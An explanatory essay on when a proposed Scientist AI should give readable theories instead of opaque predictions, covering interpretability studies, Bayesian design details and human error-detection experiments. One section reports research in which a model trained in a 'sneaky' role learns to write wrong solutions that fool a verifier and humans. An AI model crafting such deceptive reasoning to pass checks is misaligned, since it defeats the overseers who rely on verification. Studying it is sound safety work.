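# Selective legibility in scientist AI: which scientific outputs need a readable theory and which can rest on an opaque prediction

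## Opaque predictions and legible theories

Selective legibility is a policy that requires an AI system doing scientific work to supply a readable theory for some of its outputs, and allows it to supply predictions whose reasons nobody can follow for the rest. Planetary motion offers an example of each. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with 109 million adjustable parameters on simulated orbits. The network predicts a planet's next position from its past ones, and on orbits held back from training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. Newton's law of gravitation supports the same predictions with one equation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where the force between a sun and a planet is a constant times the product of their masses, divided by the square of the distance between them.

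A reader can use Newton's equation to work out by hand the pull on a planet twice as far from its sun, or ask whether the exponent is really two. With the network, the reader can only run it and look at its output. No single paper sets out which scientific outputs should come with a readable theory like Newton's and which can do without one. Partial answers appear in machine learning, the philosophy of science and AI safety.

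The question matters for Scientist AI, a proposed system that a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that explains data and estimates how probable statements are, and whose training gives it no stake in the consequences of its answers. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to scientific theories, which aim to describe how things are and leave open how they ought to be. LawZero wants to use the system for research and as a check on other AI. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the Scientist AI would forecast the likely consequences. Canada is putting 150 million Canadian dollars into the project and Germany has announced 100 million euros, according to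 TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

Bengio's team wants the system's probabilities to be calibrated. Of the statements that a calibrated predictor rates at 70%, about 70% turn out to be true. Anyone who records the predictions and their outcomes can check this without knowing the reasons behind the predictions. This is why an opaque predictor can be trusted at all, but the record is evidence only for the kinds of cases it includes.

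### What counts as a legible theory

A legible theory is an equation, a causal mechanism or a structured argument that a competent person can read, use to derive predictions, and criticise part by part. Newton's law of gravitation is an example, because a critic can question the exponent on distance without questioning how the force depends on the masses.

People often mistake an account of a network's internals for a theory of this kind. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained, testing how well a linear fit could recover true coordinates from its internal codes for position. The fit was fair (an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but the fine detail was missing, and a circular orbit came out as fuzzy clouds. A network without accurate positions cannot compute the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

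This finding is about a network, not planets, but it was useful for repairs. Liu and colleagues fed a new network continuous coordinates instead of thousands of separate bins, and added noise to its training data so that small errors would not accumulate. The repaired network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of force. But they already knew which law they were looking for. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, observe that it is usually easy to check a network for a known concept but usually very difficult to find a new one without a prior idea of it. They add that a person may understand an algorithm without learning anything about the phenomenon it models.

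An after-the-fact rationale may not describe how a prediction was made. Consider a network that reads a patient's records and returns the diagnosis "flu". Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes a program called LIME that can supply doctors with a reason. LIME queries the network about cases close to this patient's, fits a simple linear model to the answers, and presents that model as the explanation. But the linear model did not make the diagnosis. Wetzel and colleagues note that such a substitute works differently inside from the original, so it can be a highly unreliable guide to it. Researchers call the missing property faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation is what actually produced the prediction. A substitute can still teach a scientist something, but only if the scientist treats it as a separate hypothesis and tests it.

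### Short formulas that nobody understands

Short formulas are the outputs most likely to be mistaken for theories, because machines can now produce many of them. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data by building candidates from variables, constants and operators. It favors candidates that improve accuracy a lot for the complexity they add.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) successfully used the method in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a network on 30 years of real trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, with Newton's second and third laws of motion built into its design. They then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that represented force, and the best formula was Newton's law of gravitation. They wanted a formula partly because it can be connected to existing theories, which are also written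 in symbols, while a million network weights cannot.

Vafa and colleagues tried the same search on their own network after training it further on true forces. They drew five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). This formula is shorter than many in a physics textbook, but it has no distance term, so a planet would feel the same pull at the edge of its solar system as next to its sun. An advantage of such a short formula is that a reader can immediately see it is wrong.

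Short formulas that fit the data are harder to judge. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers who discover equations by machine have conflated interpretability with sparsity, meaning a compact expression made of familiar functions. They sorted 16 papers by what each seemed to mean by "interpretable". All 16 relied on sparsity. Eight also used the word to mean that a person can infer the formula's behaviour over a wide range of inputs by looking at it, and only two used it to refer to the physical mechanism. Few of the papers define the word, so Rowan and Doostan often had to infer its meaning from context. Another reader might change one or two of the classifications, but the counts would still lean heavily towards sparsity.

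Their main example is a thought experiment about a substance carried along in a fluid. Suppose that a search returns this equation for its concentration c:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0

An expert recognises the equation's terms for the rate of change, drift with the current, spreading and chemical reaction. But the last term, which multiplies the concentration by the steepness of the concentration's slope, corresponds to no known process. Even if this short equation predicts new data accurately, nobody can say why that term is there.

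In 1619, Kepler published his third law, which states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis (half the long diameter). He did not know why this was true, and Newton derived the law from his mechanics about seventy years later. Similarly, physicists had the simple equations for ideal gases decades before they could explain them in terms of molecules.

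Even the ability to see where a formula breaks down depends on what the reader already knows. Rowan and Doostan imagine fitting u = λ₁F − λ₂F² to a beam that bends by u under a force F. Above a certain force, the formula predicts that pushing harder bends the beam less, which an engineer will see at once is an artefact. If F is instead hours of study and u is a test score, the same formula predicts that too much study lowers the score, and the reader no longer has grounds to reject it.

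Rowan and Doostan conclude that a learned model is interpretable only if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a part that a model derived from such principles leaves to measurement. They accept the odd consequence that a newly discovered basic principle is never interpretable. Even more oddly, they count a very complicated formula for the energy stored in a stretched material as interpretable because everyone knows what stored energy is, and they would say the same of a full neural network in its place.

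This may well be right as an analysis of scientific explanation, but it would fail in both directions as a rule for deciding what a scientist AI must hand over. It would have rejected the law of gravitation when it was new (Huygens found the idea of gravitational attraction absurd), and it would accept an uncheckable network because the network's output has a familiar name. The definition of a legible theory given above depends less on where a formula came from than on what a reader can do with it. Kepler's laws meet that definition because astronomers could read them, derive positions from them and test each one against the sky. The laws lacked an explanation, so a rule meant to secure explanations has to require them separately. The fluid equation is a borderline case because a reader can delete the strange term and see how much worse the predictions get, but has no grounds for arguing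 about whether the term belongs.

Sparsity still has some value on this view. Rowan and Doostan themselves point out that somebody might later derive a short equation, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, while there is little hope of deriving the weights of a network.

### What makes a prediction opaque

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything in the process that bears on whether to believe the result. This condition is weak enough to cover a student who has not yet read a colleague's code. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses a stronger version, in which a scientist cannot know all of these factors, and this version is the one that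 fits large neural networks. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees, so a policy on legibility has to set a threshold.

Creel asks what exactly a person fails to know, and distinguishes three levels of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models lose some of it as programmers add patches that make the model work for no principled reason.
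- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists once ran the same model on two standard software packages and uncovered coding errors that their field had not known about.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and no amount of reading the code will reveal it.

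Creel argues that having one of these does not guarantee having another. Neural networks are an example. Vafa and colleagues have published their code, and anyone who has a trained network can inspect every weight in it. Duede argues that this openness is only mathematical. The weights have no intelligible interpretation in terms of planets or proteins, so nobody can state the rule the network has learned. Publishing a model's code and weights therefore does not make its predictions legible.

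However, Creel's levels all concern a computation, and a theory can be judged separately from the computation that suggested it. Once Lemos and colleagues had a formula, anyone could test it against observations of the planets without knowing how their network worked. Duede argues more generally that opacity causes trouble mainly when scientists treat a network's output itself as the finding that needs justification. In one of his cases, a network predicted an algebraic property of knots from their geometry with about 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Mathematicians used the network to see which geometric quantities mattered and framed a conjecture around them, and a proof of such a conjecture does not rely on the network.

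### Why safety, extrapolation and policy

Under selective legibility, a theory is needed most for safety-relevant claims, extrapolations and findings that guide public policy. The reasons differ, so these cases shouldn't simply be grouped together as "high stakes". Suppose a network forecasts river levels from rainfall and has a good record.

When a storm is heavier than any in the data, a network's past accuracy is weak evidence that its flood prediction is right. Lemos and colleagues point out that a trained network is accurate only when its inputs statistically match its training data. Until someone measures enough floods of that size to test the network, a theory is needed to support the prediction.

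A council might use the forecasts to forbid building in one neighbourhood. The forecasts may be excellent, and the storms in question may lie well within the tested range. The residents can still ask for reasons that they could dispute, which better accuracy would not provide. Creel reads the European Union's data protection law as giving people a right to ask for such reasons when an automated decision affects them.

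Suppose an AI agent then proposes to open the gates of a dam, and the network estimates a near-zero chance that anyone downstream will drown. Even one error would be unacceptable, so good average accuracy on past forecasts offers little reassurance, since the network could still make a rare, disastrous mistake in this case. A theory would give an engineer something to check before the gates open, but that helps only if people who read theories actually catch the mistakes in them.

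## How a Scientist AI separates theories from fast predictions

Bengio's team has published two designs for a Scientist AI, one in 2025 and one in 2026. In both, one part of the system writes readable hypotheses and a neural network returns quick probabilities. The team built neither design around selective legibility, but together they show the components a legibility rule would have to work with.

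### The 2025 design: a world model and an inference machine

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides a Scientist AI into a world model, which proposes causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. A causal theory here is a set of statements about the world and a record of which ones directly cause which. A small theory of a flood might state that heavy rain saturates the soil, and that saturated soil and open dam gates each raise the river.

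The world model is itself a neural network, and its output is theories. The aim is for it to generate each theory as often as that theory is probable given the data. Bayes' rule fixes this probability:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

The likelihood, P(D | T), is the probability of the data D if the theory T is true. The prior, P(T), is the theory's probability before any data come in. In this design, a theory that takes L bits to write in some chosen language has a prior proportional to 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves the prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. To train the world model, Bengio and colleagues suggest methods such as GFlowNets, which teach a network to generate objects with probability proportional to a score, in this case the prior times the likelihood.

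A Scientist AI is meant to keep many theories, instead of only the single best one, for safety. Suppose two theories are equally short and fit a river's records equally well, but only one predicts that opening the gates will drown someone. Ordinary training could settle on either theory. A world model that samples theories in proportion to their probability would produce each one half the time, so it would estimate the chance of a drowning at about 50%.

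An exact answer to a question would average over every theory, weighted by its probability:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(y | x, T), summed over all theories T

Nobody can compute the sum over all theories, because there are far too many. Even a single theory can be hard to use. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, estimating how likely grass is to be wet if it rains is easy, but working backwards from wet grass to rain means also considering snow, sleet and sprinklers. The inference machine is a neural network that approximates the answer. The world model samples theories, the theories generate artificial cases, and the network learns to answer questions about those cases. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can answer new questions quickly.

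The reason for this split is that a description of how something works is often much shorter than a method for answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while playing Go well takes a large network. The equations of physics are also short, but predicting a molecule's properties from them takes simulations that need a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues infer that a Scientist AI would need only enough real data to identify the right short theories, since the network could practise on artificial cases. They acknowledge, however, that this approach has generally done less well where a system had to learn the rules, which in Go were known in advance.

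Separating theories from fast predictions also places the opacity in the predictions. A user could ask the system for its leading theories and for more detail on any part of a justification. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the intuitive, often more precise answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the system to a physicist who knows the mechanics of flowing water but still uses intuition to predict where the water will go.

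The 2025 design assigns legibility by component, with readable theories from the world model and unreadable answers from the inference machine, whereas selective legibility assigns it by output. If an engineer asks about the dam gates, the inference machine returns a number and the world model can supply theories, but the engineer still has to check whether those theories imply that number. This is easy if the theory is simple enough to work through by hand. The design uses a network because nobody can do that in the hard cases.

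### A claim without a measurement

Bengio and colleagues also argue that their approach can be much more interpretable than a single large network trained directly on the data, and can predict at least as well. The world model can break a theory into many small mechanisms, each with a few variables, even if some contain a complicated numerical formula. Separate mechanisms should also hold up better when conditions change, because a change to one leaves the others intact. The inference machine does not need to be as readable, since it is derived from the theories.

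The paper argues for this but reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. According to the paper, researchers have tried the sampling methods only on specialised theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to generate, and have not yet shown how the methods scale.

A compact theory can still be one that nobody understands, as Rowan and Doostan's objection to sparsity implies. This weakens the argument of Bengio and colleagues, who expect the theories to be readable partly because the prior rewards compactness and compact theories resemble the ones human scientists write. The 2025 design also calls for theories to be causal models in mathematics or natural language, and a causal model with named variables gives a critic more to dispute than a bare formula does. But the prior depends only on a theory's length in bits. Anything else that makes a theory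 readable has to come from the language the system writes it in, and Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of that language open.

### The 2026 design: a Predictor and an Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* keeps the goal of approximating Bayesian probabilities but changes the explanation a user would read. The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes other statements that bear on the question. The mathematical definition of the ideal answer still includes whole causal theories, but an actual answer is explained by a small set of statements, perhaps arranged in a chain or a graph.

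These statements have to be about the world, but most training text is only evidence of what somebody wrote. The team therefore wants to label every record before training. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results count as facts, and nearly everything else is labeled as a claim by a named source. In one of the team's examples, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society published the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate statement, which the Explainer must include whenever the system tries to explain why the society made the claim. The Predictor then has to estimate whether that statement is true, so it practices judging claims as well as predicting what people write.

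The Predictor can answer in two ways, which the team names after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast intuition and slow reasoning. In system 1, the network returns a probability directly. In system 2, the Explainer proposes a few statements, the Predictor draws a truth value for each according to how probable it is, and the Predictor then estimates y on the assumption that those truth values are correct. The system repeats this and averages the results. The team describes the procedure only in words, but one way to write it as a formula is:

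Q₂(y | x) = (1/K) × Σ Q(y | x, zₖ), summed over rounds k = 1 to K

Here K is the number of rounds, and zₖ is the set of statements in round k with their truth values.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A town asks whether its river will flood tonight, and the context x consists of the weather forecast and the gauge readings. The system 1 answer is 5%. The Explainer then proposes three statements, and the Predictor gives each one a probability:

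- The soil upstream is saturated (50%).
- The storm will stall over the valley (20%).
- The reservoir above the town is full (40%).

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the three statements are independent. The Predictor estimates the chance of a flood for each of the eight combinations of true and false.

| Soil saturated | Storm stalls | Reservoir full | Chance of this combination | Chance of a flood in this case | Contribution |
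|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4% | 95% | 3.80% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6% | 60% | 3.60% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16% | 40% | 6.40% |
| Yes | No | No | 24% | 5% | 1.20% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| No | Yes | No | 6% | 10% | 0.60% |
| No | No | Yes | 16% | 5% | 0.80% |
| No | No | No | 24% | 1% | 0.24% |

The contributions add up to 18.64%, so the system 2 answer is about 19%. The system could add up the whole table for three statements, but thirty statements would have more than a billion combinations, so the design relies on random draws. In this example, an average over 100 draws would typically be within two or three percentage points of the full sum.

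If the Predictor's probabilities were consistent with one another, system 1 would also have returned 18.64%, because the chance of a flood must equal the weighted average over the eight cases. It returned 5% instead, so the network's probabilities are inconsistent. The team intends training to reduce such inconsistencies, but it does not expect any real Predictor to be fully consistent. The answer can therefore depend on which statements the Explainer picks.

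The system 2 answer, unlike the bare 5%, gives people in the town something to check and add to. If someone phones the reservoir's operator and learns that it is full, keeping only the four rows where that is true and rescaling them raises the chance of a flood to 32.5%. A resident might also point out that the list leaves out a blocked culvert.

Still, all eleven probabilities (three for the statements and eight for the floods) came from the network. If the town's engineer doubts that a saturated valley with a full reservoir floods 40% of the time, she can ask the system to explain that figure, and it will give her more statements with more probabilities attached. However long she keeps asking, she will end up with either something she can verify herself or a probability given without a reason. The system does use these statements to calculate its answer, unlike the rationales that LIME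 produces, but they may not be fully faithful, because they could omit something the network relied on.

The team calls the Explainer a computational-efficiency device. It is meant to make the Predictor more accurate, and the readable explanation is a by-product that the system "can also return". Q(y | x) denotes the answer from either system 1 or system 2, and the design has no rule for which questions require system 2.

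### When a network displaces an equation

An explanation can only be as readable as the theories it draws on. In the 2025 design, the world model could in principle output the parameters of a specialised neural network as a theory. Bengio and colleagues call this "a solution of last resort", because a list of parameters is not compact and the generator will favour any shorter theory that explains the data equally well. The 2026 design also assumes a prior that favours short descriptions. But with enough data, a network that explains the data slightly better than a shorter theory can outweigh that prior.

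The calculation is easiest in bits. If a theory gave probability p to something that then happened, recording that observation with the theory's help takes log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions mean fewer bits. The theory with the highest posterior probability is the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the bits needed to record all the data.

Suppose an equation takes 200 bits to write down and a network takes 1,000,000. The network predicts slightly better, giving each observation about 0.7% more probability on average, which saves 0.01 bit per observation. At that rate, it needs about 100 million observations to make up the 999,800-bit difference and become as probable as the equation. After the first million, it has saved only 10,000 bits, and the odds against it are still 2^989,800 to 1. Once the two are equally probable, every further thousand observations multiply the odds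 in the network's favour by 1,024. The world model would therefore switch abruptly from proposing the equation almost every time to proposing the network almost every time.

The prior protects legible theories best when data are scarce. In a laboratory with 500 measurements, the network would have to save about 2,000 bits on each one to overcome the equation's advantage. Most measurements contain less information than that, so the equation remains the preferred theory. With 200 million satellite readings, the network could replace the equation even if its improvement on each reading were too small to matter in practice.

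The figure of 1,000,000 bits is only an illustration. At 16 bits per parameter, the 109 million parameters of Vafa and colleagues' orbit network would take about 1.7 billion bits. But the shortest description of a network can be far shorter than a list of its parameters. Many parameters can often be rounded or deleted with little loss. A description can also give the training program instead of the parameters and let the network learn from the data as they arrive, so that most of the extra bits come from its poor early predictions. If the network in the example compressed to 10,000 bits, it would catch up after 980,000 observations instead of 100 million. Raw parameter counts therefore overstate how much data an opaque theory needs to catch up.

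A network can also predict better than the available equations because the system has not found the right one. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every peak without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This would keep it from overlooking Newton's law, but it would not help in fields where people have only fitted curves to data, which are the fields where a new readable theory would be most valuable.

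The amount of computation a theory requires also matters. The inference machine has to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and it tends to underestimate the fit of theories that take a lot of computation to use. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it explains why a system would use chemistry for large molecules even though quantum physics is more fundamental. Chemistry is approximate and applies only in a limited domain, but it gives answers with a reasonable amount of computation. By the same reasoning, a quick opaque network could displace a readable theory that takes days of simulation to apply, even if the readable theory is shorter.

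### Why a further rule is necessary

This calculation does not depend on what anyone will do with the answer. The switch would come after about 100 million observations whether the equation and the network were rival theories of how a dye fades or of how a drug damages the liver. Both designs select theories by compactness and fit (and, in practice, by how little computation they take to use). Selective legibility depends on how the answer will be used, so it needs a further rule.

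Changing the prior, for instance by penalising opaque theories by an extra million bits on safety-relevant topics, would only postpone the switch for another 100 million observations. It would also distort the probabilities by favouring readable theories more than the evidence warranted, on the questions where errors do the most harm. The 2026 design rules out such changes because its safety argument requires the prior and the dataset to be purely epistemic, meaning they may reflect what is likely to be true but not what people want from the answers.

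The rule fits better in the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor that decides which answers to release. The team already requires every choice in the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria, and the scaffold includes the guardrail that withholds dangerous answers. For questions in a protected class, the scaffold could call the Explainer, release its statements along with the probability, and withhold the answer if the explanation did not meet a set standard. For all other questions, it could return the system 1 number. The team does not propose this, but it would require no change to how the Predictor learns.

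The standard would have to cover the content of the statements. If the Explainer offered "the regional forecasting network predicts high water tonight", that would not count as a legible theory, because the town would still be relying on an opaque prediction, even though the statement is readable, possibly true and good evidence of a flood.

### Whether anyone can build it

All of this assumes a working system, but the 2026 design leaves important components unspecified. The team lists requirements for labelling the training data and conditions for the training objective, but gives no finished labelling algorithm and does not settle on a particular objective. The labelling matters for legibility because the labels are supposed to give the statements their meaning. If "the soil is saturated" came to mean something closer to "people tend to write that the soil is saturated", an explanation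 would be easy to read but misleading. The team replies that researchers could test for such failures by asking about the same claim as a fact and as somebody's assertion, or by translating and paraphrasing it, and then checking whether the answers are consistent. The paper reports no results from these proposed tests.

Another objection is that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. The team agrees, and says its accuracy guarantees apply given enough data and computation. For real systems, it recommends wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing how uncertain the system's own approximations are. The guarantees don't give the error of a Predictor trained with limited data and computation, and the team leaves measuring that uncertainty to future work.

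Observations alone often can't settle what causes what. A theory that A causes B and a theory that B causes A can fit the same data equally well, and a readable theory that gets the direction wrong would mislead anyone who acted on it. In the 2025 design, the system would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish its leading theories, people would run them, and the results would go into the data. Until the results distinguish the theories, the honest output is both of them with their probabilities, and a legibility rule would have to ensure that the reader sees both.

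The most practical objection is that no full-scale system exists. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that when LawZero launched in June 2025, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, starting with open-source models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund training at the scale of the leading systems. Adapting an existing language model is only a partial step, because the Predictor in the 2026 design does not start from a pre-trained language model. Its safety case depends on training with labelled data alone. The team says experiments with adapted models could still provide evidence about the method's advantages.

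In April 2026, Bengio discussed these doubts with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Wiblin's introduction mentions critics who think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering and more computing power. He also argued that, with stakes this high, it would be irrational not to try a promising method just because nobody can guarantee it will work. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it does not make the system more likely to work. His technical case is stronger, because he expects a Scientist AI to reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models and plans to start with a guardrail, which only has to estimate the risk of an action that another system proposes.

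Since then, the published progress has been mostly theoretical. LawZero (2026) announced the 2026 paper in July, describing it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and said the team was proposing experiments to test those assumptions. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the honest AI as something researchers in Montreal were building.

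## Whether readers can find errors in a legible theory

No full-scale Scientist AI exists, so nobody has tested whether readers can find errors in its theories. But researchers have tested how well people catch mistakes made by simpler models and by language models that write out their reasoning.

### A simple model in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, on all but one of them, the same predictions,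 so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The two-feature version with visible weights is about as legible as a model can be. It adds $350,000 to the price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw this version were better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they departed from its predictions about as much as people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though they would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions.

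The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model did not account for that ratio, so it priced them far too high. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to its predicted price. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The other apartment, with two bathrooms, was less extreme, and seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from its predicted price. People shown any model estimated that apartment's price less accurately than a comparison group shown none.

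A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they saw a model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but only among people who received no warning about an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who were warned, those who saw the weights corrected the model about as well as those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

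The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an engineer reading a theory of floods would know far more about the subject. But the participants understood the model well enough to predict its output and still missed a mistake that followed directly from one of its two weights. That is a problem for any legibility rule that only requires showing a theory to the person who has to decide.

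The researchers themselves found the flaw by reading the weights. They noticed how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom and designed the unusual apartments accordingly, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Legibility therefore exposed the flaw to people examining the model but not to people using it to price an apartment. For the dam in the earlier example, this suggests assigning one engineer to look for errors in the theory, and having the engineer who decides about the gates write down a forecast before seeing the system's.

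### Checking reasoning step by step

A written argument gives a reader more to check than a pair of weights does, but it can also be harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The answers improved, but the solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Before this training, contractors given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones, but they became slower and less accurate as the training went on. Their decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

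As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the large model to play either a helpful role, which earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or a sneaky role, which earned rewards for wrong solutions that did. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds. The contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the model on human judgments. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training. They were correct much more often, though not as often as when the model was trained for correctness alone.

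The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. Early ones contained several obvious blunders, while later ones might contain a single flaw, such as a wrong equation for one sentence of the problem. The human results on sneaky solutions are weak evidence, because they come from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. But they fit the rest of the experiment, and they suggest that readers find honest mistakes more easily than errors that training has selected for getting past a checker. LawZero's training rules would exclude that kind of selection, because they forbid rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers on anyone, but a developer who later tuned the explanations to win readers' approval would reintroduce it.

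Two more recent studies planted errors in the reasoning of newer models. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to judge ten solutions each to school mathematics problems and to identify the faulty step in any wrong one. Participants detected 73.5% of the errors with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram that showed the same steps as connected boxes. They also took about seven seconds less per question with the diagram. The pool contained 450 wrong solutions and only 50 correct ones, so the study provides little evidence about how often people would reject a sound argument.

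Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering, then showed its reasoning in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. Some versions contained one planted error. The table shows, for each format, how often people found the faulty step, how often they reported an error in a sound version, and how many preferred that format overall.

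| Format | Found the planted error | False alarms | Preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority vote among several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, readers most often chose the series of smaller problems, which produced the most false alarms. Developers who choose a format based on users' preferences could therefore make checking worse.

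The exact ranking is less certain. Each person checked one problem in each format, so every percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgments, and the factual problems had planted errors in only two of the formats. The results also seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that added structure helped, probably because Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps on the screen, whereas the later study used different instructions to the model for each format, so the wording, length and content also differed.

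The highest detection rates come from short problems with a definite answer. Every error that Lim and colleagues planted was a miscalculation or a false premise, which a reader could find by checking what was on the page. The apartment model's flaw was an omission, as was the flaw in the earlier flood explanation. Checking each statement in that explanation would not reveal the missing culvert to a reader who did not already know about culverts.

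Researchers plant errors because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in real scientific work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI program that searches published AI papers for mistakes. People reviewed all 316 warnings it raised in 60 papers to estimate how many were right. To estimate how many mistakes it missed, the researchers had to insert 90 of their own into 15 papers. Programs like this could help readers, but they may detect scientists' own mistakes at a different rate than inserted ones.

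### When the theory is not behind the prediction

Even a reader who catches every error gains little from checking a theory that has no connection to the answer people act on. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish being able to verify a solution from knowing how the model reached it. Someone who has verified every line of a proof can ignore where the proof came from. But when a system releases a network's numerical prediction and presents a theory as the reason to believe it, it matters whether the theory is faithful to how the network reached that prediction.

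One way this can go wrong is through distillation, in which researchers fit a readable formula to a network's outputs. The formula may match the network only on the inputs that they sampled. A simple measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree within a chosen tolerance:

fidelity = (number of inputs x where |T(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε) / (number of inputs tested)

Here T(x) is the theory's prediction, N(x) is the network's, and ε is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test inputs should be new, and some should come from conditions unlike those used to fit the formula.

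Suppose a network predicts how far a river will rise after a storm. Researchers fit a formula to its predictions for storms of up to 50 millimetres, and the formula gives a rise of 2 centimetres per millimetre of rain. The researchers set the tolerance at 5 centimetres and test the formula on ten new storms.

| Rain (mm) | Network (cm) | Formula (cm) | Difference (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
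| 20 | 39 | 40 | 1 |
| 30 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 40 | 79 | 80 | 1 |
| 50 | 103 | 100 | 3 |
| 60 | 124 | 120 | 4 |
| 80 | 171 | 160 | 11 |
| 100 | 230 | 200 | 30 |
| 120 | 301 | 240 | 61 |
| 140 | 380 | 280 | 100 |

Fidelity is 100% on the five ordinary storms and 20% on the five heavier ones. If the river spills over its banks after a rise of 250 centimetres, the formula predicts that the town will stay dry in a 120-millimetre storm, but the network predicts a flood. An engineer who checked the formula and found it reasonable would not have checked how the network reached its prediction.

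A single average can hide this. If 95% of storms are ordinary and 5% are heavy, overall fidelity is 96%. It is therefore better to report fidelity for heavy storms separately, especially if they are why anyone wanted a theory.

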